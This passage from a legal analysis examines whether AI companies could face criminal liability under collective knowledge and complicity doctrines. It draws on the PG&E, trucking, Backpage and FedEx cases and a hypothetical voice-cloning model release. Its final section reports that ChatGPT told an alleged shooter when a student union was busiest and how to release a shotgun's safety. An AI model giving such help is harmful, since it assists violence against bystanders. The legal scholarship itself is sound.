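Under the First Circuit's version, the company is probably guilty, because A's knowledge and D's signature both count as the company's own. It doesn't matter whether A's finding could realistically have reached D. Diamantis's worry about remote inferences hardly applies, since A's finding leads directly to the conclusion that the model was dangerous.

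On Sarch's version, whether the company knew of the danger when it released the model depends on why D received only a summary. The company knew if E had ordered that summaries omit bad results so that nobody senior would learn of them, but not if somebody designed the summary to save D's time. The example doesn't include the reason. A prosecutor would want to begin with whoever wrote the summary, since that person recorded the tests as passed when A had found something alarming. If the writer knew of A's finding, he or she might be guilty as an individual, and the prosecutor would have less need for a theory of collective knowledge.

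Diamantis's version would depend on evidence about other companies. The effort is easy to assess, because forwarding A's report to D would have taken almost none. The prosecutor would then have to show that nearly all comparable companies report failed safety tests to the person who approves a release. If they do, the company would count as having known. But there may be only a few comparable companies, and their release procedures may be confidential.

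Sarch's version is the fairest to the company and the one under which it is most likely to escape criminal liability. Diamantis's version best matches the ordinary reaction that somebody should have told D, but it does so by treating serious carelessness as knowledge. A legal duty to show the full test results to whoever approves a release would cover this company without stretching the meaning of "know".

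### Logs that nobody has read

AI companies learn about misuse partly from automated systems that record requests and flag suspicious ones. Suppose that during the limited trial one of these systems had flagged hundreds of requests for a frightened voice asking for money, and nobody had opened its reports.

Under the instruction in the Boston case, the unread reports would add nothing to the company's knowledge, since the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Diamantis's test also starts from facts that employees know. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own earlier stories would have exposed. According to NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, the justices held that having those stories in its files did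 not prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. They looked instead to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, whose equivalent in the release example is D. But *Sullivan* was a civil case about free speech, and the justices had special reasons for making newspapers hard to sue.

The philosophical theory of extended cognition supports a different answer. It holds that a notebook that a forgetful man always carries and trusts serves as his memory, and so is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a company might know what its monitor has recorded if it routinely acts on the monitor's output, but it would not know the contents of an archive that nobody consults. A company that automatically suspends every flagged account is treating the flags as reliable, and could not easily dismiss them later as data nobody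 had looked at.

However, a company can rely on a record without understanding it. Software can suspend an account because its requests match a pattern, without anyone at the company realising that the pattern is extortion. A court that treated this as knowledge would go well beyond the Boston case, in which people had noticed McDonough and wondered about him.

Unread logs would be more useful to a prosecutor as evidence of wilful blindness or flagrant indifference. The trial judge in Boston told jurors they could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rules. If a manager suspected what the flags would show and switched off the alerts for that reason, the manager was wilfully blind, and respondeat superior would attribute the manager's knowledge to the company. If a law required the company to review the flags and the company never assigned anyone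 to do so, jurors might find flagrant indifference, provided the statute allowed a conviction on that basis.

### The Justice Department's retreat

In June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the federal law against bribing foreign officials. They tell prosecutors to focus on misconduct by individuals and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures", according to the law firm Davis Polk. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, gave a speech about the policy the same month. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) interprets his remarks as ruling out collective knowledge theories in foreign bribery cases, which are a small part of corporate crime.

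According to Nyquist and colleagues, Galeotti and Todd Blanche, then the Deputy Attorney General, said more generally in December that prosecutors should usually seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be attributed to it. Galeotti accepted there might be exceptions, but did not want companies held liable for knowledge spread among their employees.

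These statements change little in the cases the Criminal Division usually brings. Most of those cases require intent, and judges had already refused to find that a company had intent by combining what different employees innocently knew. Nyquist and colleagues also warn companies to remain careful, because prosecutors may treat deliberately separating information as intentional misconduct in itself.

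The policy would matter more in the release example. None of the five employees is an obvious defendant, so federal prosecutors who followed the policy would ordinarily not charge the company, even if Congress had created a suitable offence that required only knowledge. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and Massachusetts courts already accept the doctrine for crimes that require knowledge. A later administration could also drop the policy. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a company that releases a model in December 2026 could face one until December 2031, almost three years after the present presidential term ends.

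## The Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline trial: aggregated knowledge in a safety prosecution

The Bank of New England case involved one customer and a handful of tellers. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, is a closer comparison for an AI company, because its safety information was spread across old files, an unreliable database and a large technical staff. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules. Several lawyers overstated what the court had decided, concluding that a company could now act wilfully even if none of its employees did.

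### The explosion and the charges

On the evening of September 9, 2010, a high-pressure gas pipeline burst under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. A seam weld had failed in a pipe that PG&E's charts described as seamless, according to a newspaper report reposted by EHSCity as *Judge upholds PG&E's convictions on pipeline safety violations* (2016).

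Regulations under the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act required PG&E to gather the existing data on each stretch of pipe near people, identify every potential threat, rank the risks, and choose an inspection method able to detect the threats. The *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014) alleges that PG&E relied on a database it had filled in the late 1990s, without quality control, from inaccurate and incomplete survey sheets. Employees, regulators, and outside auditors had alerted the company to problems with its records.

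One rule applied to pipes that might have manufacturing flaws. If the pressure in such a pipe rose above a five-year maximum, PG&E had to treat the pipe as high risk and inspect it by a method that could find those flaws. A hydrotest, which fills the pipe with liquid under pressure to see whether it holds, could find them, but PG&E would have to take the pipe out of service to run one. Checking for corrosion from outside was cheaper but could not reveal a bad weld.

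Breaking these rules was a crime only if the company did it knowingly and wilfully. Prosecutors charged only PG&E, at one stage with 27 pipeline counts and one count of obstructing the federal investigation. By the verdict, 11 pipeline counts remained. According to Courthouse News, PG&E argued in its defence that the rules were not completely clear and let engineers use their own judgement.

Judge Thelton Henderson told the jurors to decide whether PG&E had broken the rules, and that the cause of the explosion was irrelevant. Prosecutors therefore did not need to connect any breach to the deaths. The jury convicted the company on five pipeline counts and the obstruction count, and acquitted it on the other six. *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the obstruction as a letter to investigators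 in which PG&E dismissed a policy on manufacturing threats as an unapproved draft, although the company had been operating under it.

### What the grand jury and the trial jury heard

A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, and a trial jury decides guilt. In this case, the two juries heard different accounts of how a company can act wilfully.

The prosecutor told the grand jury that PG&E could wilfully break the law through the actions of all its employees, even if no single employee was to blame. PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had ever combined employees' intent in this way. He refused in December 2015. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) reports that he reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, and could be said to have wilfully disregarded that duty if its employees' knowledge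 showed that it had failed to meet it.

Taken literally, that comes close to treating any known failure as a wilful one. But Henderson was deciding only whether to dismiss the charges, and a judge may not do that because of an error in the grand jury proceedings unless it prejudiced the defendant. He also stressed that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information. The grand jury could consider whether employees had known of a duty and disregarded it, which already involves some fault.

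In July 2016 Henderson settled the jury instructions. According to Nyquist and colleagues, who cite his order, jurors could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. On wilfulness, the verdict therefore rested on the ordinary rule of respondeat superior.

Many commentators missed this change. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) said that prosecutors had won without establishing any particular employee's "guilty mind". Steve Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote for NYU that PG&E was the first company in decades to be convicted at trial on a theory of collective intent. He also wrote that the jury could infer wilfulness from the company's legal duty, which conflicts with the order that Nyquist and colleagues cite. Their account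 is more reliable here because it identifies the specific instruction. Solow may still be right that jurors could combine employees' knowledge to decide whether PG&E had acted knowingly, since the instruction about a particular employee concerned wilfulness.

Henderson's ruling on PG&E's challenge to the verdict also fits the narrower reading. He held that jurors could reasonably believe the company had deliberately chosen the cheapest inspection method, knowing it could not detect internal problems. They could infer that employees cut corners to save money despite the danger, perhaps because their pay depended partly on the company's results. Such employees were themselves at fault, rather than innocent people who each held a harmless fact.

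### The FedEx ruling

In April 2016, between Henderson's two decisions, another judge in the same federal district faced a similar dispute. Prosecutors had charged FedEx with conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, and FedEx argued that the grand jury instructions had allowed a "collective mens rea". The judge refused to dismiss the case. He found that FedEx had not shown that the instructions endorsed collective intent rather than collective knowledge, and had cited no authority casting doubt on either.

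Crudo and Schalkwyk treat the ruling as the first use of collective intent in a criminal prosecution outside regulatory offences. That reading is generous, because the ruling contained almost no reasoning. Nyquist and colleagues point out that even the prosecutors' brief suggested that the instructions concerned only knowledge. Crudo and Schalkwyk concede that the case ended before the judge had to choose a final instruction, and the PG&E case shows how much can change before that point.

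### The sick truck driver

In December 2015, Henderson took his reasoning from older cases about transport companies, especially one involving the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C. Judge Dalton's 1974 *Opinion and Judgment* sets out the facts of that case.

In 1972, too many drivers were missing work at the company's terminal in Winchester, Virginia. Managers began sending a letter to any driver who called in sick, recording the absence as unexcused. The company said a doctor's note would cancel the letter, but it never posted the policy and left dispatchers to explain it by phone. In September, a driver named Loring Nail, who had hurt his back, heard about the letter and asked for his shift back. In October, Carlton Brown did the same with an ear infection. Brown drove 110 miles before he vomited and had to stop.

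Federal rules barred haulage companies from letting drivers work when illness made it unsafe. Dalton held that the company had the "collective knowledge of its employees" and could not escape liability on the ground that no one person had put the facts together. He acquitted it over Nail but convicted it over Brown, because the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters between the two incidents. He thought the company did not have enough notice until then that its policy might push sick men into driving.

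This case is a better example of the collective knowledge doctrine than the Boston case, where the head tellers knew everything that mattered. The dispatcher who took the calls knew that Brown was ill, and the grievance showed that drivers feared the letters. Dalton combined these two facts without asking whether the dispatcher had heard of the grievance.

He also went further than the Boston judges by reading earlier cases as holding that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it, for instance by checking its own records. On that view, the unread misuse reports discussed in connection with the bank could count as the company's knowledge, provided the law required somebody to check them. That standard is much closer to negligence than to knowledge in the usual sense.

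Dalton also had to find the violation wilful. He wrote that when conduct is wrong only because a regulation forbids it, prosecutors need to prove only that the company was plainly indifferent to the rule, not that it had an evil purpose. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had taken a "hands-off" attitude and left compliance almost entirely to its drivers. In *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc* (1971), a federal district judge in Minnesota had applied the same standard to false driving logs, even though some employees handled the logs and others dealt with the company's citations and fines.

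Dalton fined T.I.M.E.-D.C. $100, the maximum for a first offence under the statute quoted in *Riss Company v. United States*, a 1958 haulage case. Later offences carried fines of up to $500. A loose meaning of "wilfully" is easier to accept when the penalty is a small fine than when the charge is a felony. Henderson may have had this in mind when he gave the PG&E jury a stricter instruction, though he could also have been trying to protect the verdict on appeal.

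### Could an AI release meet the three conditions?

The transport cases each involved a specific legal duty, a lenient meaning of wilfulness, and deliberate disregard. The release example involves no such duty, so neither A's finding nor B's complaints showed that the company was failing to do something the law required.

A legislature could create a duty to test, to keep records or to report, and the San Bruno verdict is some evidence about which works best. Egelko (2016) reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that the jurors convicted PG&E of knowingly failing to inspect and test its pipelines but acquitted it of deliberately failing to keep proper records of tests and repairs. The jurors gave no reasons, but a plausible one is that somebody has to choose an inspection method, while records can go missing over half a century without anyone deciding to lose them. A duty to keep records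 would still help prosecutors prove other breaches. A duty to report results would make it easier to find a responsible individual, because someone has to send the report or withhold it.

A duty to test AI models could be based on the pipeline rules. A company would have to list the dangers that its testers and trial users had found, test for each with a method that could detect it, and test again after any change that raised the risk. C's loosening of the filter would be such a change, like raising the pressure in an old pipe. If the company released the model without testing again, it would break the rule whatever D believed, although prosecutors would still have to prove the required state of mind.

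Such a rule would be difficult to word. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Katten Muchin Partner Steven Solow on Worker Endangerment and Collective Knowledge*, Solow compares water pollution permits with workplace safety rules. A permit sets limits that a factory either meets or does not. Some workplace rules require only "generally accepted good engineering practices", and he argues that combining such a vague standard with collective knowledge leaves people unable to tell what is criminal. PG&E made a similar argument and was still convicted on five counts, but an AI company could make it more convincingly, because engineers have tested pipes for much longer than anyone has tested voice models.

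A fixed list of tests would give clear notice but would soon be out of date. The pipeline rules instead let the operator choose among approved methods, as long as the method can detect the threats the operator has identified. That gives a company a reason to identify as few threats as possible, so the duty to gather information matters as much as the duty to test. Without a duty to gather information, the company in the release example could leave B's complaints off its list of threats and test for something else.

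Whether prosecutors could use collective knowledge to prove wilfulness would depend partly on the penalty. If Congress wrote "plainly indifferent" into an offence punished by modest fines, prosecutors could rely on the transport cases and combine what A, B and C knew. If it wrote only "wilfully" into a serious felony, a judge might well follow Henderson's trial instruction and require proof that at least one employee acted wilfully. A legislature that wants heavy penalties should therefore expect collective knowledge to help prosecutors less.

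Deliberate disregard is the condition that depends most on the facts. B's complaints arrived before D signed, so on Dalton's reasoning they might have put the company on notice, as the union grievance did. But a formal union grievance is harder to overlook than messages to one support worker. Jurors could find plain indifference if B passed the complaints to a safety team that ignored them, or if the company had given B nobody to tell. If the complaints were still waiting in an ordinary queue on the day of the release, the company looks careless at most.

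Suppose instead that C knew the law required new tests after a change to the filter and skipped them to meet E's date. C would then have acted wilfully, and the company would be guilty under respondeat superior even without the collective knowledge doctrine.

### A guilty company and no guilty employee

Prosecutors originally sought a fine of up to $562 million, twice what they said PG&E had saved by cutting safety programmes. Henderson excluded much of their evidence of illegal cost-cutting, and prosecutors dropped the request four days into the jury's deliberations. Robert Weisberg, a Stanford law professor, told Insurance Journal (2016) that the larger fine would have required a second phase of the trial with an uncertain outcome, and that the government wanted a felony conviction for its deterrent effect and stigma.

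That left a maximum of $500,000 for each of the six counts. PG&E paid the full $3 million, which San Bruno's mayor called "pocket change", according to KQED. California's utilities regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty without a criminal trial, so the prosecution added almost nothing to the company's financial penalties.

The other terms were more demanding. In its *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put PG&E on probation for five years under an outside monitor and barred it from passing the fine on to customers. PG&E had to spend up to $3 million on advertisements describing its crimes, and it expected that sum to pay for about 12,500 television commercials. It also had to perform 10,000 hours of community service, including at least 2,000 by high-level staff, which was the closest the sentence came to a personal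 penalty for management.

The U.S. Attorney, Brian Stretch, said the verdict reflected "choices and priorities set at the top", but nobody at the top stood trial. If the jurors followed their instructions, they found that at least one employee had wilfully broken the law, but the judgment does not identify that person. It is easier to be sure that somebody in a group acted wilfully than to prove it against one named manager, who would have a lawyer and could blame the others. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would probably not have helped prosecutors, because the pipeline offences, like the one in Iverson's case, required a culpable state of mind.

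The conviction looks like a weak deterrent. In January 2019 a probation officer asked the court to summon PG&E as an offender under supervision. When the probation ended in January 2022, Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, spoke of the company's "crime spree", according to a headline in Law360's *USA v. Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2014). PG&E might have behaved even worse without a monitor, but the conviction does not appear to have reformed the company.

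A law review note, *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation*, argues against convicting companies at all, using the example of a later fire caused by PG&E's badly maintained wires. It argues for punishing only the individuals who formed the criminal intent, because customers bore the cost and most employees had no say in the decisions. The complaint about cost is fair, but if prosecutors could not prove a case against any one manager, a rule limited to individuals would have meant no trial over San Bruno and no monitor. The Justice Department's December 2025 policy on charging companies may come close to such a rule in practice.

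A $3 million fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but a monitor might not be. PG&E's probation allowed court-appointed experts to examine its books and records without notice and to question knowledgeable staff. Under similar terms, before the company in the release example released its next model, an outsider could read A's full test results and ask why D had seen only a summary.

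## Ford, Backpage and FedEx: when a company answers for harm done with its product

PG&E broke rules about its own pipelines, whereas in the release example a customer does the harm. A prosecutor could charge the company either with a crime of its own, such as recklessly making something dangerous, or with complicity in the customer's crime. Foreseeing that somebody will misuse a product is seldom enough for either charge.

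### The Pinto and the Tempe crash

In the best-known attempt to convict a manufacturer of recklessness, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after the fuel tank of a Pinto caught fire and three people in the car died. According to Geltzer and Habenicht in Just Security, the prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about a dangerous design flaw and did not fix it because they wanted to save money. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

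Geltzer and Habenicht conclude that the jurors did not think Ford's knowledge and inaction amounted to recklessness. That may be right, but jurors give no reasons for a not-guilty verdict, and they may have doubted that the executives knew as much as prosecutors said. The charge is significant because prosecutors put a manufacturer on trial for homicide over the design of a car, and they did not have to prove that Ford wanted anyone to die.

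In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case declined to charge the company or its engineers, finding "no basis for criminal liability". Prosecutors later charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show while the car drove itself. She pleaded guilty in 2023.

Vasquez was easier to prosecute than Uber because her job was to watch the road and she had not done it. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to identify a decision about the software or the test programme and prove that somebody at the company knew it was unjustifiably dangerous. In the release example, the fraudster is even easier to prosecute than Vasquez because he meant to do harm.

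Geltzer and Habenicht contrast these cases with *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in a block of flats in California. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control, about 30 times, and neighbours and professionals had told her to muzzle and train them. She admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. After they killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The state's highest court later held that the charge required proof that she knew she was endangering someone's life, but not that she wanted anyone to die.

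Knoller had received many warnings about two particular dogs and could easily have muzzled them, whereas nobody had warned D in the release example. A prosecutor would also struggle to find a suitable crime of recklessness, because reckless homicide requires a death and fraud requires an intent to deceive. Existing law would more easily cover the release of a model that helped somebody poison a water supply than the release of one that helped somebody steal.

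### Backpage and the intent to help

Complicity requires more than recklessness. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an accomplice must take an active step to further the crime and intend to help bring it about. Businesses rarely state this intent, so prosecutors have to infer it from what the business did.

Backpage was a classified advertising website that, according to the judge's *USA v. Lacey Order of Acquittal*, began in Phoenix in 2004 and carried advertisements for all sorts of goods and services. In 2018 the Justice Department seized the site, calling it the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements, and charged seven people who had created or managed it. The charges included violations of the Travel Act, which makes it a federal crime to use interstate commerce with the intent to promote certain illegal businesses.

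Prosecutors alleged that Backpage's staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and then published the advertisements. Staff also coached advertisers on wording that would get past the site's moderators. When Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section, Backpage tried to attract that section's customers. It also capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

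Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its sales and marketing director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder; Scott Spear, an executive vice-president; and John Brunst, the chief financial officer. Geltzer and Habenicht's account ends with these convictions, but the judge later threw out much of the case. Brown (2024), a journalist who opposed the prosecution, reports that the judge found too little evidence to support 50 counts against Lacey, 18 against Brunst and 10 against Spear. TechYes' *Backpage founder michael lacey sentenced five years in prison* adds that the jury had convicted Lacey on only one count, for concealing money abroad. He received five years in prison and a $3 million fine, and Spear and Brunst received ten years each.

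Backpage is a weaker precedent against senior people than it first appears, because the co-founder's only conviction was for money laundering. Spear's case gives more support for holding them liable. His lawyers, in Cohen Williams' *CW prepares to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025), say that he never saw the advertisements in question or knew they existed, and that the government used a theory of aiding and abetting. They are not neutral, but if they are right about the facts, an executive can intend to promote a line of criminal business without knowing about individual transactions.

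### FedEx and the online pharmacies

In July 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring with two groups of online pharmacies that sold sedatives and other controlled drugs to people who had only filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors said FedEx had received at least six warnings since 2004, according to the ABA Journal's *FedEx is charged with shipping illegal prescription drugs*.

The DEA's *FedEx Indicted For Its Role In Distributing Controlled Substances And Prescription Drugs* (2014) alleges that couriers in three states complained that customers were stopping their trucks on the road to demand pills, and that some delivery addresses were car parks or empty houses where carloads of people were waiting. It also alleges that FedEx kept shipping for one of the groups after the man who ran it was arrested. *U.S. prosecutors launch review of failed FedEx drug case* (Levine and Ingram,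 2016) quotes an internal email in which an executive wrote that "many of these companies are fraudulent".

Google had settled similar claims for $500 million over advertisements for online pharmacies, and UPS had settled for $40 million over deliveries. FedEx refused to settle, although it risked fines of up to $1.6 billion, and agreed to let Judge Charles Breyer decide the case without a jury. On June 17, 2016, four days after the trial opened, prosecutors dropped every charge.

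Prosecutors did not say why they dropped the case, but Breyer called FedEx "factually innocent" and said it had no criminal intent. His main reason, according to Courthouse News' *FedEx Ducks Illicit Drug-Shipment Case*, was that FedEx had repeatedly asked the government to name customers who were shipping illegally so that it could stop collecting their parcels, and the DEA had been "unwilling or incapable" of naming them. AP's *Feds Abruptly Drop FedEx Drug Trafficking Case* reports that two DEA officials were ready to testify that they had never told FedEx to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

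Breyer had earlier let the charges stand despite FedEx's objection about collective intent. He based these remarks on the opening statements and on facts he treated as undisputed, and no appeal court reviewed the remarks. They are good evidence of how a sceptical judge thinks about a supplier's intent, but they do not bind other judges.

### Three differences

Geltzer and Habenicht think three facts explain why the two cases came out differently. The table applies the same facts to the release example.

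| | Backpage | FedEx | The voice-cloning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited individual advertisements and coached advertisers | It delivered parcels | It offered every user the same model |
| Did the help mainly serve criminals? | Yes, because only people advertising something illegal needed it | No, most customers were lawful | Unknown, though B saw complaints from the trial |
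| Was the business shaped around the crime? | It pursued prostitution advertisements for profit | Prescriptions were a small part of a business with revenue of $47.5 billion a year | Nothing suggests that it sought out fraudsters |

On these facts the voice-cloning company looks much more like FedEx. C loosened the filter, which may have helped the fraudster, but C did so for every user and to stop the model refusing ordinary requests. The company would look less like FedEx if C had loosened the filter because phone scammers were complaining about refusals and the company wanted to keep their business. A chatbot that answers a gunman's questions, as in the case Florida is investigating, may itself give very specific help that no employee chose to give.

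The contrast between Backpage and FedEx is less clear than Geltzer and Habenicht suggest. They write that FedEx treated online pharmacies like its other customers, but the indictment described special arrangements for them. FedEx's credit department had to approve each new pharmacy, because the government kept closing such businesses while they still owed FedEx money. FedEx also had a separate sales category for pharmacies, which protected sales staff's commissions when pharmacies moved to avoid detection. After drivers reported threats, FedEx held some pharmacies' parcels at its stations for collection.

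These arrangements protected FedEx's money and staff and did not disguise any shipments, which may be why they did not persuade Breyer. But they make it hard to believe that FedEx saw nothing unusual about these customers. An AI company would be in a similar position if it demanded advance payment from accounts it suspected of fraud and kept serving them.

Breyer gave most weight to FedEx's offer to drop any pharmacy the DEA named, which is not on the list. FedEx had no way of telling which shipments were valid. A company that runs a model on its own computers can read what users ask for, so it would have less excuse for waiting until the police identified the fraudsters. If it had published the weights, it could not see the requests of people who ran the model themselves.

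### Taamneh and the cases that followed

Most of the Supreme Court's recent complicity decisions are civil, but the justices have drawn on criminal law to decide them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), people seeking compensation for an attack by the terrorist group ISIS sued social media companies that had hosted its supporters' posts. The justices rejected the claim because liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated ISIS no differently from more than a billion other users.

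In June 2025 the justices applied the same reasoning to manufacturers. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico tried to show that the makers were accomplices to the illegal sales. All nine justices found its allegations inadequate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She wrote that an ordinary merchant is not an accomplice to every crime that customers commit with his goods, even if he knows that some crimes will occur. He has to do something to promote the crime, and failing to prevent it rarely counts unless the law separately requires him to act.

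Mexico also complained that the gun makers had failed to develop serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Kagan answered that federal law did not require them to, and that the omission did not show they had joined in anyone's crime. A prosecutor who blamed a voice-cloning company for not watermarking its audio would get much the same answer. If a law required watermarks, the company could no longer say it had no duty to act, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the company intended to help the crime.

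Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose criminal conviction the Supreme Court upheld in 1943. According to her opinion, it sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The Bureau of Narcotics had told the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source, but it still gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. A voice-cloning company would look a lot like Direct Sales if it received a similar warning and then offered bulk discounts to an account that produced thousands of tearful pleas for money.

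The U.S. Supreme Court copyright case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) has an unusually clear record of what Cox, an internet provider, knew. Over about two years, music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used for piracy. Sony pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

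All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service without substantial lawful uses. Knowing that customers would infringe was not enough. This copyright rule does not govern criminal complicity, but it shows how reluctant most of the justices are to infer a supplier's intent from its knowledge.

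Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She wrote that the law sometimes treats people as intending the results they know are substantially certain to follow from their acts. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the other person will shoot somebody with it. Cox was not liable on this approach either, because it knew which connections people had used for piracy but not who had used them.

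Sotomayor's opinion should worry AI companies more than the majority's. A company that hosts a model can often link requests to a particular account, and employees who saw an account being used for extortion calls and kept serving it would know much more than Cox did. But she wrote for two justices, in a civil case. Her reasoning also would not help a prosecutor much against D, since a fully informed vice-president could at most have been certain that some unknown user would commit fraud, and the gun makers knew as much about their own customers.

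In June 2026 the Supreme Court also made it harder to sue suppliers over human rights abuses. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) describes a lawsuit by members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, who alleged that Cisco's surveillance technology had helped the Chinese government persecute them. The justices held, by six votes to three, that neither of two human rights statutes supported such claims. The decision has little effect on prosecutions, because a general federal statute expressly makes it a crime to aid and abet a federal offence.

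### The statement on neutral tools

In August 2025, the Justice Department's Matthew R. Galeotti told a cryptocurrency audience in Wyoming that developers of neutral tools should "generally" not answer for other people's misuse, and that merely writing code "without ill-intent" is not a crime (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). Earlier that month, a jury had convicted a developer of Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'* (2025) called the speech a significant departure.

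Much of it restated existing law, which already requires an accomplice to have criminal intent. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and prosecutors who believed that a company had courted criminals would argue that it had such intent.

Galeotti's specific promises about the federal crime of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business went further. He said that in digital asset cases the department would not charge regulatory violations, such as operating without a licence, unless it had evidence that the defendant knew of the legal requirement and wilfully broke it. He also ruled out some new charges over truly decentralised software where the defendant had no custody or control of users' assets.

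He made no such promises about AI, where a similar policy would, oddly, give the most protection to releases that nobody can recall. A company that published its model's weights would have no control over what users did with them, so it would fit the description better than a company that handled every request on its own computers. Requiring proof of wilfulness would also remove the main advantage that a strict liability offence gives prosecutors.

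### Why adding up knowledge does not produce intent

If a court applied the collective knowledge doctrine in its broadest form to the release example, the company would be treated as knowing everything that A, B and C knew. If D had personally known all of this and signed anyway, D would have been reckless, and perhaps certain that somebody would commit fraud. But under the reasoning in the gun makers' case, D would be an accomplice only if D also did something to promote the fraud and intended it to succeed. Combining the employees' knowledge puts the company at most in the same position as this fully informed D, so it cannot make the company an accomplice either.

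A prosecutor might try to avoid this result with Sotomayor's point about near-certain knowledge. For example, a support worker might know that an account belongs to a criminal gang, an engineer might know that the account is generating pleas for money, and a billing clerk might renew its subscription. Together they would know enough to be practically certain that the company is helping with a particular fraud, and the prosecutor could ask the court to infer that the company intended to help.

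That would in effect aggregate specific intent, which the judge in *LBS Bank* refused to do. Inferring intent from certainty is reasonable for one person, because somebody who goes ahead while certain of the result has accepted it. In this example, the clerk renewed the account without knowing what it was for, and the two people who knew something did not renew it.

Officer liability does not solve the problem either. D and E are liable only for their company's own violations, and the company has committed none if it is not an accomplice to the fraud. Under the *Park* test, a prosecutor could avoid proving intent only if the underlying offence did not require it. A ban on releasing untested voice models might create such an offence.

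## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors in Florida are investigating OpenAI over help that its chatbot, ChatGPT, gave to a man who is awaiting trial for a mass shooting. There is no public evidence that any OpenAI employee knew about this help, whereas employees at Backpage and FedEx dealt directly with the customers who were breaking the law.

### The shooting and the chat logs

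On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and are seeking the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to TVP World. The local television station WTXL reports that his trial has moved from October 2026 to June 8, 2027.

According to prosecutors' records reported by News4JAX (2026), Ikner exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, many of them unrelated to violence. Court filings put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

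ClickOrlando (2026) quotes an exchange in which Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered weekday lunchtimes, typically between 11:30 and 1:30. The shooting began just before noon. Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. ChatGPT explained how and offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*.

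### What prosecutors have asked for

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry on April 9, 2026. *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (Caputo, 2026) reported that his office would not say at first whether it was civil or criminal. Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation on April 21. He was running for election that November, which is a reason to give his press conferences less weight than his subpoenas.

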